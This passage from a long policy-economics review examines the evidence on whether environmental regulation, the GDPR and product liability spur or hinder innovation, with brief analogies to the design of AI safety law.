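log(research spending) = *b* log(compliance cost a year earlier) + *c* log(value added) + *i* + *y*,

where value added measures the industry's size, *i* is a separate term for each industry and *y* a separate term for each year. Without the industry term, *b* was negative, because high-technology industries do a lot of research and spend relatively little on pollution control. With it, the equation compares each industry with itself over time, and *b* was about 0.15. A 1 percent rise in compliance cost therefore went with 0.15 percent more research, and a doubling with about 11 percent more.

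This average combines industries with very different results. Of the 24 that Jaffe and Palmer examined, eight had a significant positive link under both cost measures, the previous year's costs and a five-year average. One, fabricated metal products, had a significant negative link under both. For makers of radios and televisions, the estimate was −0.1 with one measure and −1.6 with the other. Jaffe and Palmer warned that results for single industries might be spurious.

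The study found that regulation had no effect on patents, even in industries where more than 40 percent of patents covered new processes. But it counted patents of every kind, so it could easily have missed an increase in pollution-related ones. If 2 percent of an industry's patents concern pollution and a rule increases those by half, the total rises by only 1 percent.

Studies that look only at environmental innovation usually find an effect. Ambec and colleagues list eight, most of them based on patents, and report a positive link in all of them. Lanjouw and Mody, for example, found that environmental patents increased one to two years after compliance costs did. Brunnermeier and Cohen also found a small increase in the United States. Such a list can oversimplify, because it counts Popp's work on scrubbers as positive. He found that patents became less common after the 1990 law, but that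 the inventions became better at removing sulphur dioxide.

### Problems of measurement

Compliance cost is a poor measure of stringency because it depends on how a company responds to the rule. Three identical factories facing the same new limit could have different compliance costs if they responded differently.

| Response to the limit | Yearly compliance cost | New patents |
|---|---|---|
| Buys filters | $5 million | 0 |
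| Invents a cleaner process | $1 million | 3 |
| Closes down | $0 | 0 |

Using compliance cost to measure a rule's stringency can hide the effect of regulation on innovation, because successful innovation lowers that cost. If the factory with the highest compliance cost produced no patents, a researcher using this measure would conclude that it faced the strictest rule and that strict rules produce no patents.

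Results also depend on which cost a study measures. In *Environmental Regulations, Induced R&D, and Productivity* (2011), Yang, Tseng and Chen found that Taiwanese industries that paid higher pollution fees did more research between 1997 and 2003, but that spending on pollution control equipment had no significant link with research. Jaffe and Palmer's positive result was based on equipment spending. Their figures also excluded the cost of meeting rules on products, such as what carmakers spent on catalytic converters.

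Patents are an equally imperfect measure of progress. The American patent office classifies inventions by technology and does not record the inventor's industry. In Jaffe and Palmer's example, a digital fuel controller from General Motors would probably count as an electronics patent. When a supplier invents the solution, as Engelhard did for Volvo, the patent may not appear under the regulated industry. Many improvements, such as better coal blending at power plants, never lead to a patent. Research spending avoids some of these problems but measures effort rather than results.

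### The European carbon market

The most convincing test compares companies covered by a regulation with similar companies that are not, instead of relying on compliance costs. Since 2005, the European Union has run a system of tradable permits for carbon dioxide from power stations and factories. The system covers only plants that meet certain criteria, such as a minimum size, so it may cover one company but not a similar company with slightly smaller plants. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) used these criteria to estimate how the system changed companies' patenting.

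"Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change" (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) found that the EU Emissions Trading System increased low-carbon innovation among regulated companies by as much as 10 percent. A plant's characteristics determine whether the system covers it, so inventive companies are less likely to have chosen to be regulated, and successful research is less likely to have distorted the measure of stringency. The comparison between regulated and unregulated companies may be less informative about the largest power companies, which have few unregulated equivalents.

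The effect on Europe as a whole was much smaller, with low-carbon patenting rising by nearly 1 percent. This implies that regulated companies accounted for only about a tenth of low-carbon patents. Calel and Dechezleprêtre found no sign that unregulated companies responded, although outside suppliers did much of the inventing for the catalytic converter. Rozendaal and Vollebergh credit fuel-economy and carbon dioxide standards with about one in eight clean car patents.

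The study also found that regulated companies did not patent less in other fields, which is evidence against the fear that research done to meet regulations displaces other research. Jaffe and Palmer's results also suggest this, because they measured each industry's total research spending. If higher compliance costs caused the increase in that spending, compliance research did not simply replace other research in the same industry.

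It could still have drawn researchers and equipment away from other industries, since, as Jaffe and Palmer note, the supply of both is hard to expand quickly. Displacement is clearer in equipment investment. Gray and Shadbegian found that strict air and water rules led American paper mills to move investment from productivity to pollution control. In AI, few people have the skills to test the most capable models, so a sudden testing requirement might at first take staff from other safety research.

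### Does innovation repay the cost?

*Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance* (Lanoie, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues, 2007) examined the links from regulation to research and from research to profit. It used a 2003 OECD postal survey answered by managers at about 4,200 factories in seven countries, roughly a quarter of those contacted. The managers rated how strict their environmental rules were, said whether they had a budget for environmental research, and rated their factory's profitability over the previous three years on a five-point scale.

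Factories whose managers called the rules very strict were more likely to have a research budget, which was associated with better business performance. Together, these two links raised performance by about 0.05 on the study's statistical scale. But strict rules also had a direct effect of −0.14, so the gain through research offset a little over a third of the loss, and the net effect was negative. Ambec and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the study, report the same conclusion from its 2011 published version.

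The exact share is uncertain. The link between research and performance was significant only at the 10 percent level, and the direct loss may be overestimated, because managers whose factories are losing money may be quicker to call the rules strict. When Lanoie and colleagues replaced the environmental research budget with total research spending, strict rules were no longer associated with more research. This could happen if environmental research displaced other research, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that it did.

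Frondel and colleagues found that strict policies were associated with end-of-pipe equipment, while companies adopted cleaner production processes mainly to save money. This challenges Porter's explanation of why strict rules should pay, which is that they cause companies to redesign their processes.

Older studies mostly found that regulation reduced productivity, which is output relative to the labour, capital and materials used. Gollop and Roberts estimated that sulphur dioxide rules cut productivity growth in American fossil-fuel power generation by 43 percent in the 1970s. Among the exceptions, Berman and Bui found that oil refineries around Los Angeles were more productive than other American refineries despite stricter air pollution rules. Standard productivity figures are also biased towards finding a loss because they include the cost of a filter but not the value of the cleaner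 air.

Timing may also explain some of the losses. Most studies compared regulation and productivity in the same year, before any research could raise productivity. Lanoie, Patry and Lajeunesse allowed for delays of up to four years in a study of 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec. According to Ambec and colleagues, stricter rules lowered productivity in the first year and had a slightly positive effect in the second. The gains in the third and fourth years more than made up for the initial loss.

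The Quebec study is the best industry-level evidence here for the strong version, but it does not fit Porter's reasoning well. If pollution is waste, the dirtiest industries should have the most to gain from reducing it. Yet Fabrizi, Gentile and colleagues (2024) point out in *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness* that the Quebec study supported the strong version only for less polluting industries. In their own study of OECD countries from 1990 to 2020, however, strict rules increased innovation and exports, especially in countries with more pollution-intensive economies. But a country's exports can grow while its regulated factories lose money, so this result cannot show that innovation covered companies' compliance costs.

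### Taxes, limits and prescribed equipment

The OECD survey is unusual because it had separate questions about performance standards and technology standards. Factories whose managers considered performance standards important were more likely to have a budget for environmental research. Technology standards made no clear difference. This contrast supports the narrow version of the hypothesis. Environmental taxes had no clear effect either, perhaps because, as Lanoie and colleagues note, few governments used them and the rates were low.

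Other studies compare market-based policies, such as pollution taxes and tradable permits, with non-market policies, such as emission limits. *Environmental Policy and Environmental R&D in the Private Sector* (Herzer, 2025) uses an OECD index that scores the stringency of each type. A one-point higher score for market-based policies was associated with nearly 40 percent more private spending on environmental research, while non-market policies had no significant effect.

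Three of the five earlier studies that Herzer reviews found that non-market policies increased innovation, measured by environmental patents, more than market-based policies did (Hassan and Rousselière 2022; Zhang, Zheng and colleagues 2022; Prokop and colleagues 2023). Herzer attributes this result to the older version of the OECD index, which mixed subsidies with regulation. It counted guaranteed prices for renewable electricity as a market-based policy and government research funding as a non-market one, so inventions that resulted from research funding could appear to result from emission limits.

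This criticism is sound, but it does not fully explain the disagreement. A 2018 study by Fabrizi and colleagues used the same older index and found that market-based policies did better. Herzer's sample is also small, with 176 observations from 14 countries, and it leaves out the United States, Germany and Japan, where companies do much of the world's research.

Herzer's comparison is less useful for AI than the one in the OECD survey. Legislators cannot yet tax the danger from an AI model, so in practice they must choose among kinds of non-market rule, and Herzer's non-market category combines limits that leave the method open with rules that prescribe equipment. The OECD survey provides some support for performance standards, but this evidence consists only of managers' opinions about which rules mattered. Ambec and colleagues also cite Johnstone, Haščič and Popp, who found that stable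 rules encourage innovation, independently of how strict or flexible they are.

### Pooling the results

Researchers have tried to settle these disagreements with meta-analysis, which combines the estimates of many studies. Cohen and Tubb's *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (2018) covered the strong version of the hypothesis. *Investigating environmental regulation effects on technological innovation* and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (2024) both covered the effect on innovation. Lah and Kotnik's *Empirical evaluation of the Porter hypothesis* (2025) instead recorded which versions the most cited recent papers had confirmed or rejected.

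| Review | Material | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Tubb | 103 publications, over 2,000 estimates | Most likely no significant effect on productivity or competitiveness |
| Zhang and colleagues | 58 papers | Positive effect on green innovation |
| *Investigating environmental regulation effects* | 49 studies, 1,276 estimates | Almost no effect on technological innovation |
| Lah and Kotnik | 84 highly cited papers, 2016–2022 | Papers confirm the weak version most often and reject the other two much more often |

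The second and third results may conflict less than they seem to. Green innovation is a narrower category than technological innovation, and Jaffe and Palmer's study shows how an effect on the narrower category can disappear in the broader one. Zhang and colleagues say their results support the narrow version of the hypothesis. But they found that command-and-control rules, the traditional alternative to flexible ones, drove green innovation most consistently and effectively, which is closer to evidence against that version.

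Results also depend on the quality of the studies. Regulation and innovation can influence each other, for example when a government tightens a limit because a cheap new technology has made it easy to meet. According to *Investigating environmental regulation effects on technological innovation*, whether a study allowed for this and the year it was published both help explain why results differ. The effect of publication year could reflect better methods or changes in the kinds of results journals publish. Publication bias could inflate the number of positive findings, because studies that find no effect are harder to publish. Lah and Kotnik's selection is especially exposed to this bias, since striking results tend to attract citations. An average close to zero across 1,276 estimates is therefore a useful check on the long lists of favourable studies.

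Cohen and Tubb found positive effects more often for whole states, regions and countries than for single companies or industries, and they consider this consistent with the strong version. But a country can become more productive without any company recovering its compliance costs. The OECD notes that a new rule may drive some companies out of the market and shift production to more productive ones. Average productivity then rises, even though the owners of the closed factories have lost money.

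Causes are also harder to establish at the country level, because rich and inventive countries may choose stricter rules. Mansouri and Tounsi (2026), in *Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness*, studied 48 countries and found that environmental taxes increased research and productivity in developed economies but had little effect in developing ones. To isolate the effect of the taxes, they used past carbon emissions and women's political empowerment to predict each country's taxes. This works only if neither factor affects productivity except through the taxes, which is hard to believe.

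### When regulation reduces innovation

Regulation can also discourage innovation, particularly when inventing something does not help a company comply. Under French labour law, a company with at least 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, used this threshold to measure how such duties affect patenting.

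They found that the share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. Companies of that size could differ in other ways, so they also looked at how companies responded when their export markets grew. Growing demand normally leads to more patents, because a new product can reach more buyers. Companies just below the threshold increased their patenting much less, apparently because successful innovation would have pushed them over it.

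Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen then used a model of the economy to estimate that the rules acted like a tax of about 2.6 percent on profits and reduced innovation across the economy by 5.7 percent. Most of the loss came from larger companies, because the rules reduced their reward for growing.

The losses were limited to incremental patents. A company that expects a major invention to take it far beyond 50 employees has little reason to stop at 49. The rules also shifted patenting towards labour-saving technology, as Hicks's theory predicts when workers become more expensive.

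An AI safety rule could have both kinds of effect. A limit on successful attacks rewards a developer for finding a better defence, but a fixed reporting duty costs about the same whatever the developer invents. If the law applies only above a certain company size or amount of computing power, developers just below the threshold may also hold back to avoid crossing it. The French results suggest setting the threshold where few companies would find it worthwhile to stay below it.

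## The GDPR and software innovation

Most of the evidence so far comes from factories, cars and power plants. For software, the best-measured case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data. The EU passed it in April 2016 and has applied it since 25 May 2018. It covers companies anywhere that handle the personal data of people in the EU, and regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is larger.

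Meyers and de Streel (2026) write that the European Commission defended the GDPR partly by arguing that it would promote innovation. They add that there is very little research on whether the Porter hypothesis applies to digital rules. Their paper, *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, was written for a think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft.

### Procedures and results

The GDPR mixes process requirements with duties to achieve a result.

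| Duty | What a company must do | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Have a legal ground, such as consent, for each use of personal data | Process |
| Records | Document how it uses data and be able to demonstrate compliance | Process |
| Impact assessment | Assess the risks before any high-risk use | Process |
| Breach notification | Report data breaches to the regulator and the people affected | Process |
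| Data minimisation | Use no more personal data than the purpose requires | Result |
| Security | Protect data to a level appropriate to the risk | Result |

The last two duties resemble performance standards, but neither sets a numerical limit. A carmaker in 1975 could test whether a car emitted more than 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons per mile. A company has no such test for whether its security is "appropriate", but it can show a regulator its records, assessments and consent forms, so it has good reason to put its effort into those.

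### The missing apps

The most alarming result comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number of apps available reached 2.8 million at the end of 2017, then fell by about 32 percent during 2018. Launches of new apps fell by 47 percent.

Few people had used the apps that disappeared, so the new apps that were never launched may matter more. If developers could predict success, they would drop only their worst ideas, and new apps' share of all app use would fall by a much smaller percentage than launches. If success were pure luck, both would fall by the same percentage. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as launches did, which is closer to what pure luck would produce. Using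 a model of the market, they estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they get from apps.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google itself had removed many of the apps. In December 2017 it announced that apps would have to support newer versions of Android, and it was getting better at catching clones of popular apps, which often contained extra advertising trackers. About 117,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March 2018, two months before the law began to apply. Apple's store, which had always cleared out old apps, had no comparable drop. Europe also accounted for less than 18 percent of the Play Store's revenue, so a European law is unlikely to have caused a third of all apps to close.

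This reply undermines most of the evidence on closures, but not the evidence on launches, which fell by about half on Apple's store too. That fall began before May 2018, perhaps because developers were preparing for the law or because both stores were filling up. The law applies to apps from every country, so there is no good comparison group for testing these explanations. A survey of 650 German app developers suggests a more modest effect. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

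### New products in German companies

The best evidence on innovation itself comes from a yearly survey of German businesses. *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023) uses answers from 6,190 companies between 2011 and 2020. Nearly every company handles some personal data, but some can innovate without it, such as those that develop new chemicals, so the survey asked managers whether data protection rules had affected their innovation. About 32 percent said the rules had hindered it and 4 percent said they had helped. The paper compares these companies with similar ones that reported no effect, before and after 2018.

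In the affected companies, the share of sales from incremental innovations (products new to the company but not to its market) rose by 1.8 percentage points. The share from radical innovations, which were new to the market, fell by 0.9 points, a large drop given that they made up only about 2 percent of these companies' sales. The share from all new products did not change significantly.

Blind and colleagues see something of a Porter effect here. They argue that the law forced companies to reorganise their data, which helped them improve existing products but took resources away from more ambitious products. Martin and von Grafenstein's literature review, *Innovation and the GDPR* (2026), suggests another explanation. Companies may simply have altered their products to comply with the law, and the survey counted the altered products as new even if customers did not value the change, in which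 case some of the apparent innovation was compliance spending.

The review also describes a study that fits Porter's argument better. Among eleven large American financial companies, those with more European business later invested more in AI and introduced more profitable AI products. The GDPR had made them put their data in order, which companies tend to postpone. But eleven rich companies are a small and unusual sample.

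Evidence from the GDPR counts against the strong version of the hypothesis. In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) compared companies outside the EU in industries that sold more to European consumers with those in industries that sold less. Profits at exposed technology companies fell by 2.1 percent while sales did not change, which suggests that compliance costs caused the loss. The effect faded within about a year. Frey and Presidente do not claim to have proved that the GDPR caused the fall in profits.

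### Investment and competition

The German study covers only the first three years, and a law can also affect innovation more slowly, through finance and competition. Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU with deals elsewhere. According to Martin and von Grafenstein's summary of this study and two follow-ups, the monthly number of EU deals fell by 22 to 25 percent relative to the United States and earlier trends, and the average deal shrank by up to 34 percent. American investors accounted for most of the decline, and young companies that relied on data were affected most. Total venture investment in the EU still grew until 2021, so the law may have slowed its growth but did not reverse it.

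Competition weakened among the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. Peukert and colleagues studied more than 100,000 websites and found that most reduced their connections to such suppliers, even where the GDPR did not apply to them. Blind and colleagues report that the market then became more concentrated, which benefited the companies that already dominated it. In a similar study, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that European websites' use of these services fell by about 15 percent after May 2018 but had largely recovered by the end of the year.

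Martin and von Grafenstein expected to find that the GDPR had little effect on innovation, but concluded that it had done significant harm. They rely heavily on surveys by Bitkom, a German digital industry association. In every year since 2020, at least 56 percent of the companies surveyed said the law had caused innovation projects to fail or had stopped them from starting any. Such companies have an interest in lighter rules. They concede that the measured effects are mostly small, but the measurements rarely extend beyond 2021.

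### Did privacy technology improve?

A law can reduce innovation overall and still induce the kind it was meant to encourage. For the GDPR, that would be technology that lets companies use data while exposing less about individuals. The best-known methods for doing this all predate May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply.

| Method | What it does | Introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Secure multi-party computation | Lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data | 1982 |
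| Differential privacy | Adds random noise so that a result reveals little about any one person | 2006 |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | Calculates with encrypted data without decrypting it | 2009 |
| Federated learning | Trains a model on users' own devices and collects only the updates to the model | 2016 |

The Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012, too late to have prompted the first three. Federated learning appeared while the EU was finishing the law, so the expectation of stricter rules could have contributed to it. The main question, though, is whether the law led companies to improve and adopt methods that researchers had already invented.

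Frey and Presidente found that privacy-related patents increased while total patents stayed the same, which suggests that the GDPR redirected invention without increasing it. However, the increase appeared only among companies that relied on European digital suppliers, not among those that sold more to European consumers. The patents also included compliance tools. One of their examples, a "Data Consent Manager", tracks permission to share data but does not make the data safer.

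Martin and von Grafenstein divide the market into tools for managing compliance and tools for analysing data privately. Sales of compliance tools, which record consent, track where data goes and document compliance, grew quickly from the mid-2010s, largely because of the GDPR. Several start-ups selling them came to be worth over a billion dollars. Tools for private analysis, such as encrypted computation and differential privacy, advanced considerably but sold poorly. The exception was synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones.

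Catalyst makers in the 1970s also gained a market from regulation, but their customers had to meet a measured limit. The GDPR's clearest requirements were for records and consent, so suppliers sold products for managing both. Most of the successful suppliers were American, although Porter expected strict rules to give domestic companies a lead. The law created demand in North America too, where suppliers could grow more easily than in Europe's fragmented market.

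Differential privacy shows how a law could set a measurable standard instead. A procedure *M* satisfies it if, for any two databases *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and any set of results *R*,

P(*M*(*D*) in *R*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) in *R*).

A smaller ε means stronger protection. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have used illegal drugs. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. A drug user says yes with probability 3/4 and anyone else with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and ε is its natural logarithm, about 1.1. No single answer proves whether that person has used drugs, but researchers can still estimate how common drug use is. A regulator could set a maximum ε for published statistics, much as the Clean Air Act set emission limits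 in grams per mile, although this would not stop a company from misusing the original data.

### Using less data

Companies can also protect privacy without inventing anything new, by using less personal data. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) found that European customers of a global cloud-computing provider reduced data storage by 26 percent and processing by 15 percent relative to comparable American companies. Martin and von Grafenstein doubt that the GDPR was the cause. European cloud use kept growing, but more slowly, and the gap was widest among manufacturers, which probably use less personal data than software companies do. A boom in American AI investment could explain much of the gap.

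Hicks's theory predicts that inventors will use less data when it becomes more expensive. Frey, Presidente and Andres tested this in *Data-Biased Innovation* (2024), using AI patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021. Companies exposed to the GDPR shifted from AI methods that need a lot of data towards methods that need less. The shift was small, with about 1.6 percent more data-saving patents and 1.5 percent fewer data-intensive ones, and AI patenting in the EU fell overall. A student thesis, Rydfors's *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation* (2025), found no significant effect on the number or type of AI patents in Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands.

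### Consent banners

The GDPR's most visible result is the consent banner, which asks visitors to let a website track them. A 2002 EU directive already covered cookies, the small files websites use to recognise visitors, but it seems to have had little effect until the GDPR arrived.

Tracking fell sharply at first. In one study that Martin and von Grafenstein cite, European news and media sites placed an average of 87 third-party cookies on European visitors' devices just before the law applied, and 32 just after. The number then rose to 58, still a third fewer than before the law. Other studies found a fuller recovery or no fall at all.

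Only about 5 to 15 percent of people refuse online tracking. This may reflect the design of consent banners more than what people want, because websites commonly use banners that steer visitors towards accepting everything. When a large telecommunications company asked its customers for consent again, 72 percent agreed to some data collection, but fewer than 5 percent agreed to share their location, and even fewer agreed to let other companies have their data.

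Consent banners have given people who dislike tracking an easier way to refuse it. Otherwise, they are mostly a compliance expense. They let a website record consent while collecting nearly as much data as before. This practice arguably breaks the law, but regulators have tolerated it. Similarly, if an AI law required users to accept a warning before using a risky model, developers could record that acceptance without making the model much safer.

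### How much of the harm is uncertainty?

Companies may have dropped even projects that the GDPR would have allowed, because they did not know what it allowed. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, argue that the evidence that uncertainty hinders innovation is more consistent than the evidence that regulation itself does. They cite research on American medical devices, where the first device of a new type took about a third longer to get approval than later ones. The delays shrank when regulators published objective guidance.

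Experience with the GDPR gives this argument some support. Six years after it took effect, nearly 80 percent of German companies in Bitkom's survey had not fully implemented it, and a similar share called legal uncertainty a major problem. At one European public institution, economists had to limit their collection of prices from websites in case they picked up personal data from product reviews. The law's effects also seem to depend on how countries apply it. Researchers at a German university hospital struggled to share medical data, while practice in the Netherlands and Austria appeared more supportive. In Finland, research using medical registries suffered after a 2020 national law but not after the GDPR.

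This evidence does not show how much innovation clearer rules would have saved. Companies that complain of uncertainty may also dislike the restrictions they do understand, and surveys cannot easily separate the two complaints. Martin wants to loosen the restrictions on using data, while von Grafenstein thinks the GDPR's text is already fairly flexible and wants clearer, more efficient ways to apply it.

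Their disagreement bears on the narrow version of the Porter hypothesis. The GDPR leaves companies free to choose their methods, as Porter recommended, but gives them no measurable target. According to the review, this often paralyzed companies. The law provides for codes of conduct and certificates that could have made compliance clearer, but regulators made the procedures so complicated that companies have hardly used them.

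In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital rules. The changes would clarify what counts as personal data and bring the cookie rules into the GDPR. Negotiations were still under way in July 2026, and Paal (2026, *Reformimpulse für den EU-Regulierungsrahmen*) expected the final talks between the EU institutions in early 2027. Until those talks end, a company deciding whether to invest in privacy technology cannot be sure which uses of data the law will restrict.

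## Product liability, from medical implants to chatbots

The GDPR specifies which records companies must keep, even if it is unclear about how well they must protect people's data. Product liability lets people sue the maker of a product that injured them, but leaves the maker to work out how to prevent injuries. Porter recommended this kind of freedom for environmental rules, but in 1990 he called American product liability "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation" and wanted a systematic overhaul. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, quote this verdict and test it on medical devices, where they find much less damage to innovation than Porter feared.

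### Negligence and strict liability

A company pays for an injury under negligence only if its product was less safe than the law requires, but under strict liability it pays even if it took every reasonable precaution.

Suppose a product has a 2 percent chance each year of causing an accident that does $100 million of harm, so the expected harm is $2 million a year. A safer design would cost $600,000 a year and halve the chance of an accident, cutting the expected harm to $1 million. Society gains from the design, but whether the company gains depends on the law and the company's finances.

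| Situation | Expected damages, old design | Expected damages, safer design | Company's gain after paying for the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| Negligence, court expects the safer design | 2.0 | 0 | +1.4 |
| Negligence, court accepts the industry's usual design | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Strict liability, company can pay only $30 million | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Strict liability, victims can prove the cause in one case out of four | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.35 |

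Negligence can give a company a stronger reason to adopt the design than strict liability does, because a company that meets the court's standard pays no damages. But once the company meets that standard, negligence gives it no further incentive to reduce risk. If engineers could halve the risk again for another $200,000 a year, a strictly liable company would save a further $500,000 in damages, while a company under the negligence rule would save nothing unless courts raised the standard. Strict liability thus works like Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides, which rewards every reduction, while negligence works more like a fixed emission limit.

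Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, points out that under strict liability, users have no reason to be careful if the manufacturer pays for every accident, so economists usually want courts to take the user's own carelessness into account.

American product liability is nominally strict, but in many states a plaintiff who claims a design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. A company that invents a safer design may therefore create evidence for lawsuits over products it has already sold.

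### When the threat is too weak

The last three rows of the table show how the incentive can fail. A company with $30 million has no financial reason to worry about the other $70 million of harm. Some AI developers are very rich, but a model that helped someone start a pandemic could do more harm than any company could pay for.

Proving causation is a more immediate problem. A person who dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot may also have been ill or lonely, and no court can know what would have happened without the chatbot. The written record makes it easier to establish what the model wrote than what effect it had. Self-driving cars have raised similar difficulties. Fodouop (2023), in *The Road to Optimal Safety*, reports that the few lawsuits over their crashes had ended in settlements or technical dismissals, or were still pending. He argues that a regulator with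 access to the cars' data could reconstruct crashes better than courts can.

Another problem is that a company can escape liability by being no worse than its rivals if courts judge it by industry custom. Courts do not always accept this defence. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for cargo lost in a storm because his tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried them. But custom can also count against a better product. Galasso and Luo cite an experiment in which judges preferred older products with familiar dangers to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average.

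### Liability and research spending

Viscusi and the economist Michael Moore published the first large study of liability and innovation in 1993. They compared big American manufacturers in the 1980s, using the cost of liability insurance to measure how much liability each faced. At the average cost, liability increased research spending relative to sales by about 15 percent, so a company that would otherwise have spent 2 percent of its sales on research would have spent 2.3 percent. Liability increased research spending at low and moderate insurance costs but reduced it at very high ones. The effect was stronger for research on products than on production methods, as one would expect if companies were trying to avoid lawsuits over their designs.

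The direction of causation is uncertain. Viscusi notes that industries with rapid technological change have high liability costs, which he takes as a sign that courts dislike new technology. Inventive companies may therefore attract lawsuits, which alone would produce a link between liability and research.

Galasso and Luo read the study as evidence that liability encourages innovation on average. Viscusi is less optimistic about his own results, emphasising the negative effect at high costs and doubting that consumers would always think the extra safety worth its price. He also cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who credited limits on liability with preventing 24,000 accidental deaths in the United States between 1981 and 2000.

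Lawsuits can lead a company to drop a product even when the company wins. The drug company G. D. Searle spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending a contraceptive device that brought in $11 million in sales, then stopped selling it, according to an encyclopedia article by Viscusi.

### Doctors' liability and medical patents

Changes in malpractice law provide better evidence of cause and effect. From 1985 to 2005, American states differed in whether and when they capped damages for pain and suffering. Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, found that patents on medical instruments fell by about 14 percent under the caps, with most of the effect appearing after five years. If liability discouraged innovation, these patents should have increased. The caps had no effect on patents for non-medical measuring instruments, so a general decline in those states' research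 is an unlikely explanation.

Galasso and Luo attribute the fall to weaker demand from doctors. Surgeons who fear lawsuits will pay for devices that make mistakes less likely, and a cap on damages gives them less reason to do so. The pattern across specialities supports this explanation, since the effect was largest in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and insignificant in dentistry and optics. The effect was also absent among the most frequently cited patents, so the caps do not seem to have discouraged the most important inventions.

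As with the catalytic converter, the law put pressure on one group, but another did much of the inventing. If hospitals and banks were liable for harm from the AI systems they use, they might likewise demand better safeguards from developers.

### The implant suppliers

Liability had the opposite effect when it fell on companies with little to gain from the product. In the 1980s an American company called Vitek made a popular jaw implant, which contained about five cents' worth of material from the chemical company DuPont. DuPont earned a few thousand dollars from the implants. The implants began to break apart and damage patients' bones, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had much more money. According to *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019), DuPont faced 651 lawsuits from 1,605 patients and spouses. It won every case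 that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost over $40 million.

DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, and other large suppliers did the same. In a survey from the time, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers.

Galasso and Luo describe the decision with a simple model. At price *p*, implant makers buy 1 − *p* units of a material that costs nothing to produce. The supplier expects lawsuits to cost it *l* for each unit, so its profit is

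(*p* − *l*)(1 − *p*),

which is highest when *p* = (1 + *l*)/2. A small rise in *l* makes the material more expensive and leads implant makers to buy less. Once *l* reaches 1, no price that anyone would pay covers the expected loss, and the supplier leaves the market.

Patents on implants fell by 36 percent after 1990 compared with patents on other medical devices. Galasso and Luo excluded jaw and breast implants, the two products at the centre of the lawsuits, so the fall shows that the harm to innovation spread to other implants. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This difference makes it less likely that patents fell simply because patients had lost confidence in implants. Suppliers' own patents on plastics did not fall, since implants were a tiny part of their business.

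In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from such lawsuits as long as they had no part in designing or making the implant. Patenting began to recover gradually four or five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more. That estimate doesn't subtract the harm from injuries that some devices might have caused.

They suggest that the same thing could happen in AI, where small companies build products on general-purpose technology from large ones. A frontier developer might earn a few thousand dollars from a start-up's medical chatbot and become the target of every lawsuit if the start-up failed. It could then refuse to serve medical companies. But the case for copying the 1998 exemption is weak. DuPont sold an ordinary material and had no part in the implant's design, whereas an AI developer trains the model and is often best able to correct its faults.

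### Innovation during a lawsuit

Galasso and Luo's 2024 study of lawsuits against manufacturers themselves follows 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a major set of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40 percent less likely to apply for approval of a new device in the affected category. The drop for competitors in that category was about half as large. New products returned to their earlier rate from about the second year after the lawsuits ended, and other categories did not decline.

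The companies' patenting did not decline in the meantime, and a larger share of their patents concerned safety. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits also led to fewer reports of death and injury, although Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients had used each device.

Companies may have delayed new products partly because a redesign can be used as evidence that the original was defective. The rules on such evidence vary between states, and lawyers advise caution about changing a product while a case is open. Liability can therefore encourage a company to invent a safer product but discourage it from selling it, much as airbags stayed out of cars after they had been invented.

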